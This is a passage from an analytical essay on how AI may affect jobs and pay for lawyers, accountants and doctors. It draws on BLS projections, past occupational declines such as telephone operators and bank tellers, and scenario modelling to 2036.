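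For accountants, by contrast, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected too little growth. Its *Accountants and Auditors* (2022) projected that employment would grow by 6% between 2021 and 2031, from 1,449,800 jobs. By 2024 there were 1,579,800 jobs, 9% more than in 2021. Much of this growth was recovery from the pandemic, as total employment grew by 7.4% over the same period.

The outlook for paralegals has changed most. Bloomberg Government's *BLS Jobs Predictions Optimistic; Legal Unemployment Up* (2020) reports that the 2019–29 edition of the BLS projections showed big gains for them. Projected growth was 1.2% in the 2023–33 edition and 0.2% in the next, so most of the growth projected in 2020 disappeared within five years.

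Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026) provides one early test of the Bureau's more recent judgements about AI. It covers 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, that the Bureau had flagged as exposed. Their employment fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. One year is not much evidence, but the Bureau seems to have picked occupations with weaker employment growth than average.

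These cases are too few to give an average error for 800 occupations. They do suggest that a cautious method avoids false alarms, as it did with truck drivers, but that a forecaster who relies on it will probably underestimate a fast decline.

### The projections to 2035

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its 2025–35 projections in August 2026. In the table, the rows for lawyers, paralegals and accountants come from the previous year's edition.

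| Occupation | Jobs at the start | Decade | Projected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | About 860,000 | 2024–34 | +4% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 376,200 | 2024–34 | +0.2% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,579,800 | 2024–34 | +5% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 | 2025–35 | −6% |
| Physicians and surgeons | 862,800 | 2025–35 | +4% |
| Nurse practitioners | About 320,000 (2024) | 2025–35 | +41% |
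| All office and administrative jobs | About 18.8 million | 2025–35 | −4.0% |
| All jobs | 170.3 million | 2025–35 | +3.5% |

The newer edition seems to have changed little for the first three. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects legal occupations as a group to grow about as fast as average to 2035, and Data USA's *Accountants & auditors* still gives about 5% growth for accountants.

On these figures, AI reduces the work of support staff much more than that of the professionals they support. The 2025 article explains why the Bureau expects this in law. AI can search and summarise documents, which is a large part of a paralegal's job. Lawyers will work faster too, but somebody has to check the output for errors, and clients may prefer advice from a person. Cheaper services could also bring in more clients. The Bureau reasoned from what it knew in June 2024, when AI tools were much weaker,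 so the claim that they can't supply legal context needs checking again. The Bureau has already lowered its projection of employment growth for lawyers, from 5.2% in the 2023–33 edition to 4% in the next.

The Bureau expects nurse practitioners to gain about four times as many jobs as doctors. It attributes their growth to team-based care, not to AI, but the forecast fits Abbott's view that an occupation's future depends on which other occupations can claim its tasks.

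The Bureau of Labor Statistics also projects annual openings, from which a forecaster can estimate the share of workers who leave an occupation each year. Its *Physicians and Surgeons* projects 22,100 openings a year. About 3,100 of these come from growth, so the other 19,000 replace doctors who retire or change occupation, which is 2.2% of all doctors. The same calculation from the Bureau's projections gives about 3% for lawyers (31,500 openings) and about 7% for accountants (124,200 openings). In its *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, all 144,100 openings a year replace clerks who leave, which is nearly 10% of them. Employers could therefore shrink accountancy about three times as fast as medicine without dismissing anyone.

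### The new exposure categories

With the projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics began to publish a rating of each occupation's exposure to AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains that the ratings combine five outside studies. Three estimate how much of a job AI could do or speed up, and the other two use records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. The Bureau ranked the occupations within each study, took the median rank for each kind of study, and used a clustering program to sort the occupations into four categories, from low to very high. According to TechInformed, 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, are in the top category.

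The categories are relative, so some occupations would rank as highly exposed even if AI could do very little. The three studies of potential exposure assume AI is no more capable than it was in mid-2023. All five studies treat an occupation's tasks as independent, which ignores the difference between weak and strong bundles.

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) reports that the Bureau expects occupations with higher exposure to AI, on a measure based partly on real use of Claude, to grow less by 2034. This compares one estimate with another, not with actual job growth. The two are also not fully independent, because the Bureau had already lowered some of its projections on account of AI.

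### Hinton and the radiologists

The parts of Hinton's 2016 forecast fared differently. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He concluded that hospitals should stop training radiologists and added that there were already plenty.

The ten years have now passed, and his forecast about the technology was partly right. Soon after he made it, software matched or beat radiologists on some narrow tasks. Chicago Booth Review reports that the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US regulator. These products flag urgent scans, measure organs and help draft reports. But in the strongest trial, the Swedish one on breast screening, at least one radiologist still read every scan.

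His forecast about jobs was wrong. The Bureau counted 28,200 radiologists in 2024 and 28,700 in 2025, and expects 29,600 by 2035. Mousa's article reports that training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in 2025, and that radiologists' average income was $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. Prices rose by a little over a third in that time, so the real gain was about 9%. On the Bureau's measure, which leaves out self-employed doctors, radiologists' median pay was $420,860 in May 2025, the third highest among the specialties it lists.

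Following his advice would have made the present shortage of radiologists worse. A doctor who started training in radiology in 2016 qualified in about 2021. If nobody had started after that, and radiologists had left at the average rate for doctors, there would have been roughly 8% fewer of them by 2025 than in 2021.

Hinton based his forecast of how many radiologists hospitals would need on what the software could do. He left out the rest of the radiologist's job, the growing number of older patients, and the time hospitals take to change how they work. The Bureau expects AI to make radiologists more efficient, but not by enough to offset the growth in demand for health care.

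Other forecasters of this kind have missed their dates. Haug's hypothesis failed the test she had set for 2009, and in 1965 the computer scientist Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within 20 years. But a missed date is better evidence about timing than about the outcome. The number of lift operators was still growing 25 years after the self-service lift appeared, before it fell. The radiology forecast is famous because it failed, so it would be a mistake to treat it as typical.

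### Frey and Osborne's scores

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged 70 of the occupations by hand. They then trained a statistical model to predict those judgements from nine features of each job, such as how much persuasion or manual dexterity it needs, and used the model to score all 702.

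Frey and Osborne's model put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation, meaning a probability above 70%. Accountants and paralegals each scored 94%, lawyers 3.5%, and physicians and surgeons 0.4%. Frey and Osborne suggested that the change might take a decade or two, and did not try to estimate how many jobs would be lost. Many readers still took the 47% as a forecast of job losses. That forecast has done badly so far, since total employment grew from 147.7 million in 2013 to 170.0 million in 2024.

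The scores could still be useful if the occupations they ranked as risky had done worse than others. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, tested this on 70 occupations between 2019 and 2024. The table shows some of their results, followed by two occupations from the Bureau's figures.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Change in jobs | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
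| Telemarketers | 99% | −51% | 2019–24 |
| Switchboard operators | 96% | −47% | 2019–24 |
| Proofreaders | 84% | −33% | 2019–24 |
| Technical writers | 89% | +9% | 2019–24 |
| Sales representatives for services | 85% | +14% | 2019–24 |
| Bank tellers | 98% | −39% | 2010–25 |
| Accountants and auditors | 94% | +9% | 2021–24 |

On average, employment fell by 3% in the 36 high-risk occupations and by 6% in the moderate-risk ones, while the low-risk ones did better than both. The high-risk group declined less than the moderate-risk group because these are simple averages, which count the tiny occupation of fashion and art models as much as any other, and the number of models rose by 131%. Without models, the high-risk group also shrank by about 6%.

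Models distort the pay figures in the same way. Average pay in the high-risk group rose by 26%, the most of the three groups. Without models, it rose by about 23%, roughly in line with inflation.

Frey and Osborne's scores therefore distinguished the safest jobs from the rest, but did little to rank the others. Some of the declines had little to do with computers, such as the 42% fall in jobs for roofers' helpers. The sample is also unusual, because Broady and colleagues used only occupations that rank near the top or bottom on a newer measure of how well AI suits them.

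The low scores for lawyers and doctors are less reassuring than they look. Frey and Osborne thought computers would struggle with three things: handling objects in cluttered places, creative work, and social skills such as negotiation. Broady and colleagues argue that AI has since become better at all three. They cite a 2025 study in which language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with about 56% for people. Writing and programming, which Frey and Osborne mostly rated as fairly safe, now rank among the work AI is best suited to.

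Even so, employment in the 38 occupations best suited to AI by this newer measure rose by 4% between 2019 and 2024, about as much as total employment. In the 35 least suited, employment fell by 1%.

### Forecasts that disagree

Current forecasts of how fast office work will decline differ widely. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Deming wrote in Forked Lightning in 2024 that AI would eventually make administrative assistants and financial clerks extinct, but that this might take half a century. The table converts these forecasts and the Bureau's into annual rates, taking extinction to mean a 90% fall in clerical work's share of jobs.

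| Forecast | What declines | Period | Implied annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Number of office and administrative jobs | 2025–35 | −0.4% |
| Deming | Clerical work's share of all jobs | About 50 years | −4.6% |
| Amodei | Number of entry-level white-collar jobs | Five years | −13.9% |

For Deming's half-century forecast to hold, office work would have to decline nearly twice as fast as it did between 2012 and 2022. At that decade's rate, about 2% of Americans would still hold office jobs of this kind in the 2070s.

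The decline Amodei forecast is faster than the collapse of film processing, and it covers a large part of the economy. The number of telemarketers fell slightly faster than that between 2019 and 2024, but no large group of occupations in the census records has declined nearly as fast. Recruitment can also fall at about that rate, since PwC's American firm planned to cut its entry-level intake by 13% a year. People soon move out of entry-level jobs, so employers could halve the number of those jobs within five years mainly by not hiring. His unemployment figure is harder to reach this way, because the young people who were not hired would also have to fail to find other work. When telephone exchanges changed to dial, most of the young women who would have become operators found other jobs.

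The Bureau assumes full employment in the final year of its projections, which describe how jobs would be divided among occupations if nearly everyone who wanted work had it. The projections would show no rise in unemployment whatever AI did, so they are not evidence against Amodei on this point.

Deming is less sure that AI will replace people who analyse information and make decisions, a group closer to lawyers and accountants. He argues that people reason well from very little data, whereas AI does best with many examples. He also points out that in business the right choice often depends on what a competitor will do. If both companies use the same AI, the one with better people should win. His further point that models are never fully up to date is weaker now that many can search the web. He was extrapolating from the AI of 2024 and acknowledges that faster progress could prove him wrong.

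Forecasters agree more about doctors. Three professional forecasters on the *Physicians* page of Metaculus, a forecasting website, expect little change from AI, citing demand for health care, legal accountability and patients' wish to deal with a person. Becker's *The physician shortage by specialty* reports that a federal health agency projects a shortage of more than 81,000 full-time doctors by 2035. If that is right, AI would have to make doctors roughly 9% more productive before any of them lacked enough patients. But forecasts of the number of doctors have been badly wrong before. In the 1980s McKinlay and Stoeckle worried about a projected surplus of 150,000 doctors.

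## What the earlier declines imply for lawyers, doctors and accountants

Forecasts of how fast office work will decline range from 0.4% to almost 14% a year, and the evidence so far doesn't show which is closest. But we can work out what each rate would mean for someone entering law, medicine or accountancy, and which assumptions lead to it.

### How far hiring can fall before anyone has to leave

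*Occupational openings and separations*, a note by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, defines an occupation's openings as its change in employment plus its separations. If 4% of workers leave each year and the occupation shrinks by 1.5%, employers hire 2.5% of the workforce instead of the 4% that would keep headcount steady. Openings fall by 37.5% and nobody loses a job. If the occupation shrinks by 6% a year, hiring stops and another 2% of the workforce has to leave annually.

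The 4% is invented, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes real rates for 2024–34. The table applies three past rates of decline to them: 1.5% a year, the rate at which office work's share of jobs fell after 1980; 3.5%, roughly the rate for bank tellers since 2010; and 5.6%, the rate for telephone operators after 2000. The last three columns show how far hiring would fall below the level needed to replace everyone who leaves.

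| Occupation | Stop working each year | Change occupation each year | Separation rate | Decline of 1.5% | Decline of 3.5% | Decline of 5.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, except surgeons | 2.1% | 0.4% | 2.5% | −60% | Hiring stops, 1.0% pushed out | Hiring stops, 3.1% pushed out |
| Lawyers | 1.8% | 1.4% | 3.2% | −47% | Hiring stops, 0.3% pushed out | Hiring stops, 2.4% pushed out |
| Accountants and auditors | 3.1% | 4.2% | 7.2% | −21% | −49% | −78% |
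| Paralegals | 3.2% | 7.2% | 10.4% | −14% | −34% | −54% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.5% | −13% | −30% | −49% |

Each year 10.6% of bank tellers leave the occupation, the same as the average for all occupations, so banks could reduce the number of tellers by 3.5% a year by hiring about a third fewer. Lawyers and doctors leave their occupations at a much lower rate, so law firms and hospitals shrinking that fast would have to stop hiring them altogether and still lay some off. A decline that accounting firms could manage by hiring a fifth fewer accountants would remove three in five openings for new doctors.

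The rates understate how often people leave their occupations. According to BLS's *Occupational Separations Methodology Frequently Asked Questions*, a worker counts as leaving only if they spend at least four months outside the labour force or move to a different major group of occupations. An accountant who becomes a financial analyst stays in the same major group, so the move does not count. Employers therefore have a little more room to reduce staff through departures than the table suggests.

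Accountants may have less room than they seem to, though, because more than half of their separations are moves to other occupations. If AI also reduces the management and finance jobs they move to, their separation rate could fall towards the 3.1% who stop working each year, which would leave accountancy with about as little room as law has now.

Long training makes it harder for medicine to adjust to a fall in demand. An American who starts medical school in 2026 will spend four years there and at least three in a residency, and so will look for a first permanent post in 2033 or later. Schools and hospitals can cut only future intakes, so a fall in demand around 2030 would still affect people already in training.

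### Lawyers: the trainee's work first

Garicano describes an autonomy threshold, the level of ability at which AI can complete a task alone. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of one of his talks, compares AI below the threshold to cruise control and AI above it to a self-driving car. The threshold is higher for messier work. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* reports one of Garicano's examples of clean work on which AI is already crossing the threshold, a junior lawyer drafting a routine contract clause.

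Drafting and research are among a new associate's most expert tasks but are supporting work for a partner. In Autor and Thompson's model, automating them should therefore lower starting pay and raise the partner's. Pay usually falls in the model because newcomers enter the occupation, which is harder in law because only licensed lawyers can practise. But many lawyers work outside the large firms and earn much less, and AI could let more of them produce the drafts for which large firms now pay a premium. The pressure on starting salaries would therefore probably be greatest at the highest-paying firms.

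Paralegals are more exposed than lawyers, for a reason similar to the one behind the decline of secretaries. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows why an employer might merge two jobs once AI does part of one. It treats a job's wage bill as the total skill its tasks need multiplied by the total time they take. An employer who combines tasks pays for all the skills during every hour, but avoids the cost of handing work from one person to another.

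Suppose a worker's cost is the skill they need multiplied by the hours they work, and a person who does two tasks needs the skills for both. Searching a file takes 2 units of skill for 2 hours, drafting takes 3 units for 3 hours, and handing work from one person to the other costs 7. Two people cost 4 + 9 + 7 = 20 and one person doing both costs (2 + 3) × (2 + 3) = 25, so the firm employs a paralegal and a lawyer. If AI does the search and leaves a check that needs 1 unit of skill for 1 hour, two people cost 1 + 9 + 7 = 17 and one costs (1 + 3) × (1 + 3) = 16, so the lawyer does the checking and the firm no longer needs the paralegal. The numbers are only illustrative, but managers took over their secretaries' typing in much the same way.

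Clients will also do some of the work themselves. Companies' legal departments can use AI to do work they used to send out. Individuals can ask a chatbot, but many of them would never have paid a lawyer, so only some of their questions replace paid work.

### Accountants: routine work, much of it unprotected

AI mostly takes over accountants' less expert tasks, such as sorting transactions and reconciling accounts. Something similar happened after 1980 to accounting clerks, who became fewer but better paid. Accountants who move into interpreting results and advising clients could likewise do well. The comparison is less encouraging for graduates, because firms hire them to do the routine work.

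AI may not stop at routine work, since the best score on *DAYJOB*'s finance tasks roughly doubled from one model to the next. If AI can make the judgements that now separate a senior accountant from a junior one, Autor and Thompson's prediction reverses and pay falls.

Accountancy is also the easiest of the three for outsiders to enter. American law reserves little tax preparation or bookkeeping for licensed accountants, so software firms and business owners can take over this work without a change in the law. The routine work that large firms already send to India with written instructions is easier to give to software, as happened with document review in law. Some of the job losses would therefore be among accountants in India and would not appear in American or British figures.

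### Doctors: diagnosis and the nurse practitioner

Autor and Thompson think doctors' pay may fall if AI enables others to diagnose patients. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants could earn more as they take on work that used to be closed to them, and rural patients who can't find a specialist could get better care. Autor and Thompson compare this to Uber's effect on taxis.

Garicano calls this arrangement "AI above", in which the machine's expertise helps a less-trained worker who still makes the decisions. He contrasts it with "AI below", in which one expert directs many AI systems, as a law partner might. Medicine is already adding less-trained workers in large numbers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of nurse practitioners will grow from 336,300 in 2025 to 474,100 in 2035, while the number of family doctors will grow from 114,300 to 118,000. That is about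 37 added nurse practitioners for each added family doctor.

The forecast fall in doctors' pay is uncertain. Giving nurses wider powers had not clearly reduced family doctors' pay by 2009, though nurses did not have AI then. Surgeons should lose the least, since diagnosis is a smaller part of what patients pay them for. Family doctors and specialists who mostly interpret tests are more exposed, though radiologists' record pay shows that high demand can hide AI's effect on pay for a long time.

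Insurers may cut doctors' pay before competition from nurses does. Medicare bases its fees partly on the time and effort a service takes, and in 2026 it cut that part of the fee by 2.5% for many services because it assumes doctors become more efficient. If AI shortens a task, insurers have a reason to pay less for it.

### A range for 2036

The number of people in a profession depends on how much of its service customers want and how much each person produces. For small yearly changes,

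*n* = *g* − (1 − ε)*p* − *c*

where *n* is the growth rate of the profession and *g* is the growth in demand without further gains from AI. *p* is the yearly rise in output per person that AI causes, ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, and *c* is the share of work that moves each year to clients or other occupations. The formula assumes that firms pass the whole saving on to customers. If they keep some of it as profit, prices fall less and so does the number of people they need to meet demand.

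The Bureau's projections give a *g* of about 0.5% a year for lawyers and accountants. Its *critical and analytical thinking*, a table of occupations that rely on that skill, shows the number of lawyers rising from 859,000 in 2025 to 903,300 in 2035. Demand for doctors is projected to grow faster, by about 1.25% a year, because the Bureau expects 4% more doctors by 2035 and a federal agency expects the country still to be about 9% short. The Bureau has already lowered some projections because of AI, so *g* may count a little of AI's effect twice.

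The other inputs are judgements. ε is 0.5 for lawyers, since cheaper advice would bring in some people who now go without. It is 0.3 for accountants, because a company needs only one set of accounts however cheap they become, and 0.6 for doctors, because many patients are already waiting. The table gives three cases for *p* and *c*.

| Case | Lawyers | Accountants | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | *p* 1.5%, *c* 0 | *p* 1.5%, *c* 0 | *p* 0.5%, *c* 0 |
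| Middle | *p* 4%, *c* 0.5% | *p* 4%, *c* 1% | *p* 1.5%, *c* 0.5% |
| Fast | *p* 8%, *c* 1.5% | *p* 8%, *c* 2% | *p* 4%, *c* 1% |

If *p* is 1.5%, after ten years AI saves about 14% of the hours that the same work takes now. At 4% it saves a third, and at 8%, 55%. Doubling a junior lawyer's productivity at drafting alone would save about 15% of the week, so in the slow case for lawyers, every firm has by 2036 gained roughly what trials found with AI from 2024. The figures for doctors are lower because much of their work is physical or face to face, and AI scribes have so far saved them only minutes a day.

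| Profession | Case | Change a year | Change by 2036 | Hiring, compared with replacing every leaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Slow | −0.25% | −2% | −8% |
| Lawyers | Middle | −2.0% | −18% | −63% |
| Lawyers | Fast | −5.0% | −39% | Stops, 1.8% pushed out each year |
| Accountants | Slow | −0.55% | −5% | −8% |
| Accountants | Middle | −3.3% | −28% | −46% |
| Accountants | Fast | −7.1% | −51% | Almost stops |
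| Doctors | Slow | +0.4% | +4% | +16% |
| Doctors | Middle | +0.15% | +2% | +6% |
| Doctors | Fast | −1.35% | −13% | −54% |

In the slow case, demand for doctors would grow faster than 0.4% a year, but the number of training posts limits how many doctors there can be.

In the middle cases, the number of lawyers falls a little more slowly than the number of secretaries did from 2004 to 2024, and the number of accountants falls about as fast as the number of tellers did. Accountancy shrinks most in every case, but it is the only one of the three professions that could halve in ten years without pushing anyone out, if accountants kept leaving at today's rate. Lawyers would be much worse off than accountants in the fast case, although their profession would shrink less.

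The results for lawyers are sensitive to ε. In the middle case, the profession would shrink by a third if ε were 0 and stay the same size if ε were 1, meaning that sales rose as fast as prices fell. Nobody has a good estimate of ε for lawyers. Much of the need for legal help is unmet, but free chatbots might meet it before cheaper lawyers do.

When the decline starts matters nearly as much. Headcount has not yet fallen in any of the three professions, so a late start is quite likely. If the decline in the middle case for lawyers began only in 2031, after five more years of 0.5% annual growth, the profession would be about 7% smaller in 2036 instead of 18%.

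A range for pay is harder to estimate. In Autor and Thompson's data, a fall of one unit in an occupation's expertise went with about 18% lower pay. Even a fall of half a unit in a decade would be huge by past standards, and it would imply a fall in relative pay of around 9%. Average pay in each profession could therefore plausibly rise or fall by up to about 10% relative to other occupations by 2036. Pay will change more for some groups within each profession, because partners and senior auditors may gain while people in their first jobs lose.

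AI's effect on individual workers will also depend on their skills. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model workers who are better at some of their tasks than at others. When AI automates one task, the rest become more important. If it automates drafting, a lawyer who drafts slowly but handles clients well gains, while a brilliant drafter who handles clients badly loses. Freund and Mann find that moderate exposure to AI benefits workers on average.

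### AI learns what nobody wrote down

The comparison with past declines has several weak points, each of which affects the inputs above. One is that earlier software could only follow rules that a programmer had written. Autor and Thompson cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 observation that "we know more than we can tell". People recognise a face or make a persuasive argument without being able to list the steps, so programmers could not automate these tasks. A diagnostic program built on ten variables would never discover that an eleventh mattered, whereas current AI learns from examples and can find the eleventh itself.

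This is a serious objection to drawing reassurance from the professions' own history. The number of lawyers and accountants grew as computers spread from the 1970s to 2022, partly because computers could not make the judgements their work requires. Freidson's view that a profession keeps its knowledge ahead of what machines can do also depended on that limit.

Autor and Thompson reply that automation has not always started with the least skilled. Factories eliminated the work of skilled handloom weavers soon after 1815, and working-class living standards took about five decades to start rising. Machines have therefore taken over expert work before, though in crafts that didn't require licences. The effect on pay and jobs depended on which tasks were left for people, and the same question applies to AI.

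In most cases AI can't turn its unstated knowledge into rules a person could follow, so a doctor who has to justify a decision can't simply inspect the AI's reasons. Where professionals must check an answer by working it out themselves, *p* will be lower than AI's ability suggests.

### AI improves while firms adjust, and spreads quickly

AT&T spent decades reorganising around a switching machine whose basic job stayed the same, but a law firm that reorganises around AI in 2027 will have a much better system by the time it finishes. As AI improves, it can go from assisting professionals to replacing them. In chess, a person and a computer together briefly beat either alone, but later the person added nothing. Autor and Thompson think customer service may be going the same way. Trials in which professionals do best with AI's help could reflect a similar temporary phase, and in one of the diagnosis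 trials GPT-4 alone already outscored the doctors who used it.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics relies on the historical record, in which technology's effects on occupations "tend to be gradual, not sudden". Rapid improvement in AI might even slow the change, since a firm has reason to wait if next year's system will need a different reorganisation. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still be working in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but less sure about 2040 and 2050. The fast case is therefore more plausible for the 2030s than for the next three years. Autor and Thompson also take seriously a future in which AI does every kind of work better and more cheaply than people. The formula above would be useless in that future, because it assumes that extra demand still creates work for people.

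AI has also spread faster than the switchboard's replacement did. Chicago Booth Review reports that people have taken up generative AI faster than any other technology for which comparable modern data exist, including the personal computer and the internet. But using a tool is much easier than reorganising a firm. In Denmark, chatbots were common by late 2024 but had not measurably changed earnings or hours.

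Quick adoption of AI probably matters most among clients. Banks lost branch business to phones that customers had already bought, and clients can likewise use a chatbot even if their law firm changes nothing. The speed of adoption is therefore a better argument for a high *c* than for a high *p*.

### The occupations that declined are a biased sample

Tellers and telephone operators are in the evidence because their occupations declined. Decline was less common or slower in groups of occupations chosen less selectively. Only 13% of Swedish employees in 1985 worked in occupations that Edin and colleagues counted as declining. Jobs in the occupations that Frey and Osborne had scored as high-risk, excluding fashion models, fell by about 1.2% a year between 2019 and 2024.

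By that second figure, a typical occupation that experts expect to shrink does so more slowly than lawyers and accountants do in the middle cases. The middle cases assume a faster decline because AI can already do much more of these two professions' work than computers could do of the work in most high-risk jobs in 2013. That assumption is a judgement, and a forecaster who gives more weight to the historical record than to AI's capabilities should choose something between the slow and middle cases.

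People also choose the reassuring examples selectively, citing radiology because it survived Hinton's forecast. *radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that several features of the specialty make it a poor guide to other work. It accepts that offhand remarks by machine-learning researchers are not reliable economic forecasts, but argues that AI can already outperform people even at bedside manner. If patients come to agree, that would weaken an important reason to expect doctors to keep their work.

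### Do bundled jobs resist?

Garicano and colleagues make the most developed argument that professions will hold up better than clerical jobs did. In a strong bundle, AI helps with the work but the worker stays and keeps most of the revenue. Garicano sorts jobs into three tiers: jobs made up of clean tasks that anyone can verify, strong bundles such as radiology, and jobs that rest on authority and relationships. He expects only a few per cent of jobs to fall in the first tier and most careers in the second.

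This would stop a rise in *p* from displacing people. It fits a hospital consultation well, because the doctor questions, examines and reassures the patient at the same time, and what the patient says changes what the doctor looks for. It fits a tax return or a standard contract badly, because the client can provide the facts at the start and judge the result at the end.

Bundles can also weaken. Garicano says that unbundling is the real threat to workers, and that if coordination becomes easy, AI will do more of the tasks and leave a smaller job that many more people could do. Gans adds that AI can change how tasks are divided between jobs without automating any of them, if it reduces the information lost when one person hands work to another. Shared computer records did something like this to pharmacists' work. AI that summarises a patient's file accurately could make it easier for a nurse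 practitioner to take over from a doctor. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) argues more generally that tasks from a broken bundle can regroup into new occupations.

Employers can also choose to split up a job's bundle of tasks. Law firms did so when they gave document review to temporary lawyers, and AT&T had little trouble reassigning its operators' other duties. Garicano concedes that there is little good research on which bundles will survive.

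An occupation's survival is also a fairly weak standard. *The task is not the job*, in Garicano's newsletter Silicon Continent, describes how many people expected online booking to eliminate travel agents. The occupation survived, but the number of agents halved in 15 years. Bundling tasks into one job can protect the workers who remain without protecting the size of the occupation or its junior jobs.

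### Licences and liability

The law reserves some work for lawyers, doctors and accountants, whereas telephone operators had no licence. Garicano thinks liability gives human workers a further advantage, because somebody has to pay when an AI agent breaks a contract or harms a third party. People also care whether a procedure was fair, particularly when they can't judge the outcome.

How much the rules protect lawyers varies a lot from place to place. In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities, including conducting litigation, appearing in the higher courts and preparing certain property documents. Ordinary legal advice is not one of them, so a company can sell it through a chatbot without employing a solicitor. Most American states forbid anyone but a lawyer to give legal advice on a person's particular situation, which protects much more of a lawyer's work.

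Regulators have also begun to allow AI in reserved work. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The system drafts the letters and court documents but can't propose case law. The client has to approve each step, and named solicitors remain responsible for what the system does.

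In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with the company Doctronic that lets AI renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. It covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the system refers uncertain cases to a doctor. The company also took out malpractice insurance for the AI, which is one way to pay for harm caused by its mistakes.

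The two schemes show that a regulator can open reserved work to AI one task at a time, without abolishing the profession's licence. They don't show that regulators would let AI make a first diagnosis or argue a case, because renewing a prescription that a doctor has already chosen takes about the least expertise of any reserved task in medicine, and debt letters are similarly simple. Some regulators are restricting AI instead. Illinois, for example, banned it from providing therapy in August 2025.

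Even if licensing rules stay in force, they protect the right to sign off on work more than the hours spent producing it. If a lawyer must spend ten minutes reading each AI draft before signing it, one lawyer working 1,840 hours a year can sign about 11,000 documents. The law then guarantees lawyers some work, but far less than writing the documents takes. Courts could raise that minimum by punishing careless checking, and they have begun to do so by fining lawyers for false citations.

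Audit jobs probably have the strongest regulatory protection, because a federal board inspects how auditors reached their opinion as well as who signed it. If the board accepts AI's testing of a company's records as evidence, an audit will need fewer junior staff. If the board requires people to do the testing, people will keep that work however good the software is.

Ownership rules also matter. Most American states prevent outsiders from owning law firms, but Arizona dropped its ban in 2021 and in 2025 approved a law firm owned by the accounting firm KPMG. Partners who own their firm may hesitate to replace associates because they expect to choose their successors from among them. An outside owner has less reason to hesitate. Doctors' experience since 2012 suggests that ownership can change hands within a decade.
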